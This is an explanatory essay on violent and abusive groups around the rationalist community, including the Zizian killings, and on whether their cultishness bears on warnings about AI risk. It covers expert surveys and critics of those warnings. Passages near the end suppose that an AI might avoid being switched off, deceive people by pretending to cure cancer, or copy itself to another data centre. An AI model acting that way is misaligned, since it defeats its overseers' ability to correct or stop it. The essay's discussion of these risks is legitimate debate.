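Prosecutors say that in November 2022 three Zizians who were facing eviction attacked Curtis Lind, their 80-year-old landlord in Vallejo, California, and ran a sword through him. Lind survived and fatally shot one of them, Emma Borhanian. Six weeks later someone shot and killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025 someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the first attack. Three days after that, the US Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group, died in a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont. Four of the six people killed were outsiders.

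Nobody has yet stood trial for any of these deaths. California prosecutors charged Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao over the 2022 attack, including Borhanian's death, because state law can treat a killing provoked by a crime as murder. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reports that a judge then suspended the proceedings against Dao over concerns about Dao's fitness to stand trial. The trial is now due to start in January 2027. The Vermont news site VTDigger reports that Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Lind, has pleaded not guilty.

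In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that the chief prosecutor said he was certain she had been in the house and arranged the deaths, but didn't know who had helped her. She had denied it in a letter to the media the year before.

Teresa Youngblut, accused of shooting Maland, has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Youngblut's lawyer had been waiting 18 months for the government to share its evidence, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in the case in more than a year. The judge said she would supervise the sharing of evidence from then on, according to *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026).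 LaSota faced no charges over any of the killings when Courthouse News reported on the group in 2025. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge, and in March 2026 a judge agreed to have her fitness to stand trial assessed.

### How former members explain it

Brennan interviewed ten people associated with these and similar groups, and others who knew the community in its early years. Brennan is a rationalist too, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. They were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with an outsider, but Brennan may also share their blind spots. The investigation can show how people explain what happened to them, but without a comparison group, such as people who left abusive churches or start-ups, it can't show whether the same conditions usually lead to abuse.

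Several interviewees thought Yudkowsky's Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads them as implying that people who learn to think better can become brilliant, happy and among the few who shape humanity's future. Some newcomers want an authority who will remake them in this way. Instead they find ordinary people, and techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a therapy workbook. Yudkowsky keeps his distance from community organising and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and Brennan doesn't accuse him of exploiting the disappointed newcomers.

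The promise appeals most to people who badly need their lives to change. Most members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to afford a room in the Bay Area. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were particularly likely to join. Leaving is very hard for someone with nowhere else to go. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences, depending largely on whether they feel secure enough to object or leave.

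Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, even if that looks odd. This is dangerous when the reasoning is long. If an argument has ten independent steps, and each is 90 percent likely to be right, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some people who decide to think for themselves aren't good enough at it. Others distrust experts and look for someone who seems wiser. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

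Brennan's most extreme example comes from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose. According to Brennan, the Zizians believed an obscure version of it in which you should always escalate when threatened. Refusing to give in can deter some threats. If a threat costs a blackmailer $1 to make and brings in $10 if the victim pays, it is worth making only if the chance of payment is above one in ten, so a person known never to pay should receive fewer threats. But refusal only deters people who predict it and care about it. A landlord who wants his rent, or an agent who stops a car, probably hasn't predicted it, so escalating just starts a fight.

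Several interviewees also blamed consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Dill convinced some of his followers that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, so it seemed to follow that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional energy it took to cure him. They could always imagine achievements large enough to outweigh what they gave up.

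Members of the worst groups spent much of their daily lives talking about each other. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign that someone would let down their comrades. Brennan thinks that after five hours of this, any small conflict will seem profound and impossible to solve.

Such groups also had few outsiders to tell them that this was strange. Leverage researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised within the organisation, which also provided meals and handled their mail. Its research teams kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't restrain the others. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would ask several others about it and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. The wider community unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage staff had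 to defend their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them.

### What the fear of AI adds

Many rationalists expect AI to match human intelligence very soon, and many of them think it will kill everyone unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. Someone who believes this might reason that lowering the risk by one in a billion would save, on average, eight of the world's eight billion people, and so come to see taking an afternoon off as a moral failing.

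But few people have the skills to work on AI safety or policy, and the vulnerable people whom the Sequences attract are often in no state to learn them. Brennan describes people who drift between small grants and badly run nonprofits, or who join any project that might help. Some keep having the long psychological conversations because they believe their depression or procrastination is stopping them from preventing human extinction.

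The same beliefs can make people feel very important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians called theirs "a story in which they matter". He thought that giving every action great meaning was empowering, but also made people obsess about whether they were bad. They lost their sense of proportion, so that a gunfight with the police might feel no more important than an argument over the dishes.

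In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor described something similar at an established organisation, MIRI, where she was a researcher from 2015 to 2017. As its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, the institute grew secretive and instructed researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because open discussion might make it come sooner. Someone told her that if she doubted it was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She added that Yudkowsky would reject that argument.

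In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and believed she had destroyed significant parts of the world with demonic powers. She asks whether this is surprising, given that she had spent over a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post could destroy the world.

Her explanation is disputed. The blogger Scott Alexander blamed one of her collaborators. She replied in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, and noted that her first post's score on the forum had fallen from above 200 to 61 since his comment. Her former employer accepted in a reply that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Her breakdown also involved drugs and lost sleep, so it can't show that beliefs about AI were the cause. But those beliefs plausibly shaped it, since her delusion was so close to what people had been telling her.

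A group can also become abusive without any fear of AI. Brennan's account of Black Lotus has little to do with AI, and the Zizians quarreled about animals, gender and money as well as AI.

### Benton House and the Center for Applied Rationality

Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, read the same essays and had the same fears as members of the abusive groups. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that he used to get out of bed because the "lightcone", rationalist slang for the whole future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He learned, and found work as a programmer. Other residents remembered writing stories, playing games and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. The house expected a lot of its members, but it gave them skills they could use if they left.

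CFAR is a harder case, because its purpose is to change how people think. Brennan credits it with testing new techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropping the techniques that didn't seem to make people happier or better off. Taylor, however, wrote that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, including psychotic breaks with talk of demons. A former employee of both replied that the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind, and another person said that their friendships outside the movement had grown stronger while they worked at CFAR. Brennan's and Taylor's accounts may be compatible, because Brennan is mostly describing CFAR's workshops, whereas Taylor is describing a loose social circle for which neither organisation was clearly responsible.

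The best comparison is between teams at Leverage, because they shared an employer and much of their housing and theory. The team developing a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days on Connection Theory did not. This supports Brennan's view that groups do better when they work on something that can visibly fail, but the difference could also be because steadier people chose to work on the cryptocurrency.

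### Human nature or the beliefs?

Many academics think that abusive groups control people through threats, sleep deprivation or isolation, and that the beliefs are mostly an excuse. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs were the core of the problem. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay is closer to the academics' view, since he argued that ordinary human nature is enough to make any group cultish.

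If human nature explains nearly all of why groups become abusive, a chess club and a group that expects human extinction should become abusive about equally often, provided they work equally hard to avoid it. If the interviewees are right, some beliefs are much more dangerous than others. Yudkowsky partly allowed for that possibility when he listed odd beliefs and lofty goals as risk factors.

The two accounts are compatible if human nature explains why people in a small, isolated group come to agree with its most confident member, and the group's beliefs explain what they do next. The group is more dangerous if that member has theories about retaliation than if the theories are about a harmless subject such as chess.

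The evidence for the role of beliefs is weaker than the interviewees' confidence suggests. People are often wrong about why they did something, and they may find it less painful to think they followed a bad argument than to think they were manipulated. Brennan says that anything written about the Zizians is speculative, because there are no former members to ask, but also says that their violence was "really actually" due to their decision theory. Brennan's main example is Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so LaSota had little chance to control him. But reporters have connected Snyder to Youngblut through a marriage licence, and the alleged motive for killing Lind was to stop Lind from testifying, which can be explained without decision theory. Benton House also shows that people can believe the future depends on them without things ending badly.

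These groups also complicate one piece of Yudkowsky's advice. He wanted groups to be slow to expel people, because losing the moderates makes the rest more extreme. Leverage was very slow to do so. It moved people between teams instead of firing them, so it kept some whom Connection Theory was harming and others who were harming their colleagues. CFAR, by contrast, stopped inviting LaSota after staff raised concerns. That may well have protected its events, but it couldn't moderate the people who left with her. Taylor thinks the splinter group selected for people with an unusually strong sense of guilt.

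Brennan's remedies are habits to keep up, like the "constant effort" that Yudkowsky called for. Brennan advises individuals to keep friends outside the community, to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to distrust long arguments, especially those that conclude it is fine to hurt someone. Brennan advises the community to stay in touch with people in troubled groups without making them defend the group, to be honest about how few newcomers will get jobs in AI safety, and to consider agreeing on things that nobody should do, such as murder, however good the argument seems.

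The advice about work, housing and therapy helps even members who misjudge their group's reasoning, because people find it easier to leave when their landlord isn't also their boss and therapist.

### Is the community unusually prone to this?

One commenter says cults form in the community at far above the normal rate, but one of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder happen everywhere, but people talk about them more when they come with an elaborate philosophical justification.

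Nobody has the data to show whether abusive groups form unusually often around the rationalist community. If three formed in 15 years and the community averaged 3,000 people over that time, the rate was one group per year for every 15,000 people. If the community averaged 30,000 people instead, the rate was one for every 150,000. At those rates, the United States, with about 340 million people, would produce roughly 2,300 to 23,000 such groups a year. Nobody knows the actual number, and it would depend heavily on the definition. Taylor points out that ordinary companies often do serious psychological harm to their employees, and few people would count them as cults.

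Publicity also distorts the count. Rationalists publish long accounts of what went wrong in their own organisations, and journalists read them. A miserable sales team or a controlling house church is much less likely to leave such a record. To make a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose similar communities in advance, such as Bay Area start-ups and meditation centres, and look equally hard for abuse in all of them.

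## Does the charge bear on whether AI is dangerous?

People who call the rationalist community a cult often go on to dismiss its warnings. But even if the people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are cultish, it doesn't follow that AI won't cause one. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but experiments have shown that benzene is a ring. Likewise, whether people could lose control of an AI system depends on the system and on how they build and run it.

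Cultishness does bear on whom to trust with AI. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls Anthropic's employees "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably" and wants someone to intervene. He is predicting how people will behave, so their character is relevant. But if the people building AI were cultish, that would be a reason to worry more about AI.

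### What a group's agreement is worth

The charge also matters because most readers can't check the technical arguments about AI, so they rely partly on how many informed people are worried. That number is a reliable guide only if those people made up their minds separately. In a cultish group, members copy one another and doubters leave (Yudkowsky's "evaporative cooling"), so the members' agreement is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

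To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a reader gives an AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, and experts are twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it isn't. Each independent warning then doubles the reader's odds, and ten multiply them by 1,024. If all ten experts are repeating one source, their warnings together only double the odds.

| Who agrees | Odds | Probability |
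|---|---|---|
| Nobody the reader has heard | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Ten experts repeating one source | 2 to 19 | about 9.5% |
| Ten experts drawing on three independent sources | 8 to 19 | about 30% |
| Ten independent experts | 1,024 to 19 | about 98% |

Departures can mislead a reader as badly as copying. Suppose the group once had twenty independent experts, and the ten who saw no danger have left. If each expert who sees danger doubles the odds and each doubter halves them, a reader who starts at 5 percent would still be at 5 percent after counting all twenty, but would end up at 98 percent after counting only the ten who stayed.

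A reader who decides to ignore the group goes back to 5 percent, not to zero, because a group that would raise the alarm whether or not there was danger gives no evidence either way. To go below 5 percent, the reader would need evidence that the members are more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. So the charge, if true, removes one reason to believe in the danger but isn't evidence against it. The reader still has to weigh the arguments separately, and can also ask how many people outside the group are worried.

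### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports its latest results, from a 2024 survey. All the respondents had published at top AI venues, and Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly bad and lasting way, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority.

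This may not be an increase. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team wrote in 2023 to everyone it could reach who had published at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal, about 20,000 researchers in all. The survey invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents. Grace describes the other surveys as very similar.

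Only 15 percent of those invited took the 2023 survey. The 2024 rate was probably lower, since Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who didn't take part that year. If 20,000 people were invited, 1,580 replies would be about 8 percent. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, half of the respondents would correspond to a third of all researchers, or a quarter if they were three times as likely. Even a quarter would be far more people than the rationalist community could account for.

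Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that committed safety researchers produced the result. In 2023 she looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to be repeating a group's doctrine, but their estimates are worth less as expert judgements for the same reason.

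The wording is a bigger problem. The question combines extinction with "disempowerment", and AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions don't specify how AI would kill everyone or what it would be able to do. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern.

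The form of the question may also affect the answers. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means a minuscule chance would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. She also admits that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. The survey is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, but decent evidence that many ordinary AI researchers take the danger seriously.

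Grace's team isn't fully independent of the rationalists either. In 2022 she sent some invitations under the name of MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, though using MIRI's name made no clear difference to how many people replied.

Other surveys had similar results, but they asked about different things. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for AI safety, compared with 47 percent in Grace's 2016 survey. It defined safety broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, so someone could want more of it without fearing extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the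 most advanced AI.

### How independent the experts are

The best-known experts worried about AI risk are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. After leaving Google in 2023, Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 percent. In September 2026 he told the BBC's Newsnight that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade was "not unreasonable", Ball reports in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Bengio also began campaigning in 2023 and warned of a "catastrophic impact".

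Later that September, the two joined twenty other researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in warning that losing control of AI could, in the most extreme case, lead to extinction. The Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) adds that they want regulators to station inspectors inside AI companies. LeCun, who now runs an AI company, does not share their worry.

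Alexander uses Hinton and Bengio to answer a different accusation, that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or to get governments to shut out smaller rivals. He also points out that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was already discussing the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. This is convincing, since Amodei can't have been promoting either company in 2013.

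But the same history partly supports those who say the fear spread from one small community. Amodei's 2013 discussion was with Yudkowsky and others, about MIRI's strategy. Alexander is a leading rationalist blogger and a co-author of "AI 2027". Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, calls Yudkowsky the "ur-figure" for most of modern AI safety culture and notes that he has been publishing papers on the danger since at least 2008. Goedecke, who has read all of the Sequences, considers the fear sincere, but people can sincerely hold a fear that they learned from the same source.

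The idea of AI designing ever better AI is older than the community. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it has a long history. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1965, fourteen years before Yudkowsky was born, and asked whether people could keep such a machine under control.

People can also learn an argument from someone and then check it. Hinton spent decades building neural networks, so his agreement would add some evidence even if he had first met the argument in a rationalist's essay. An employee who picks up the same view from colleagues without checking it adds much less. Nobody can say exactly how many independent sources there are, but the number is probably between the extremes in the table.

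The worried experts also don't act as a bloc. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the signers.

In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Three years earlier the center had published a one-sentence warning about extinction, which Amodei signed alongside Hinton and Bengio.

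People who publicly denounce each other's companies are unlikely to agree about the danger merely out of loyalty. The dispute doesn't show that none of them are cultish, because cultish movements quarrel too, as Ayn Rand's followers did. The signers of the November statement weren't all worried about extinction; they included people who want faster AI development and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a longstanding sceptic of AI doom.

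### Critics of the arguments themselves

Five days after that statement appeared, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) attacked the predictions of doom. He started with the worse of the two endings of "AI 2027", in which an AI brings worldwide prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate for money, but Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

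The story is easy to mock, but a detailed story is always less likely than the general claim it illustrates. Someone who finds the drones absurd has rejected one way AI could cause a catastrophe, and there might be others.

Pinker's more serious objections go back to his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't imply a desire for power. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved in competition with one another, whereas engineers design AI. He also thought it incoherent to imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but stupid enough to misunderstand what people asked it to do.

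People who fear AI reply that it could be dangerous without desiring power. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. It could also know exactly what people want and still pursue something else that its training had instilled. The reply shows that a catastrophe is possible in principle, but how likely it is depends on what goals training produces and whether developers can detect bad ones in time.

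Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text that a critic could answer. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in being right. That is a reason to trust their word less, just as cultishness would be a reason to trust the rationalists' word less, but their argument still needs an answer. As their title implies, a prediction that no observation could count against is useless, but parts of the case for concern can be tested. Researchers can check whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist being switched off, and whether AI is speeding up AI research.

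Ball is more concerned with who frames the debate than with the probabilities. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public and cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions most people can't understand. He thinks journalists then assume that the people who make the technology know best. He is right that being able to build a system doesn't make someone an authority on the future of humanity. But his own examples of earlier warnings include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was speaking for an AI company.

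Goedecke addresses a simpler objection, that someone would just turn a dangerous AI off. He replies that an AI able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre. He remains undecided about the risk as a whole. He thinks the behaviour of current AI agents supports many of the early worries, but that today's models are much more like humans than the alien minds early writers imagined.
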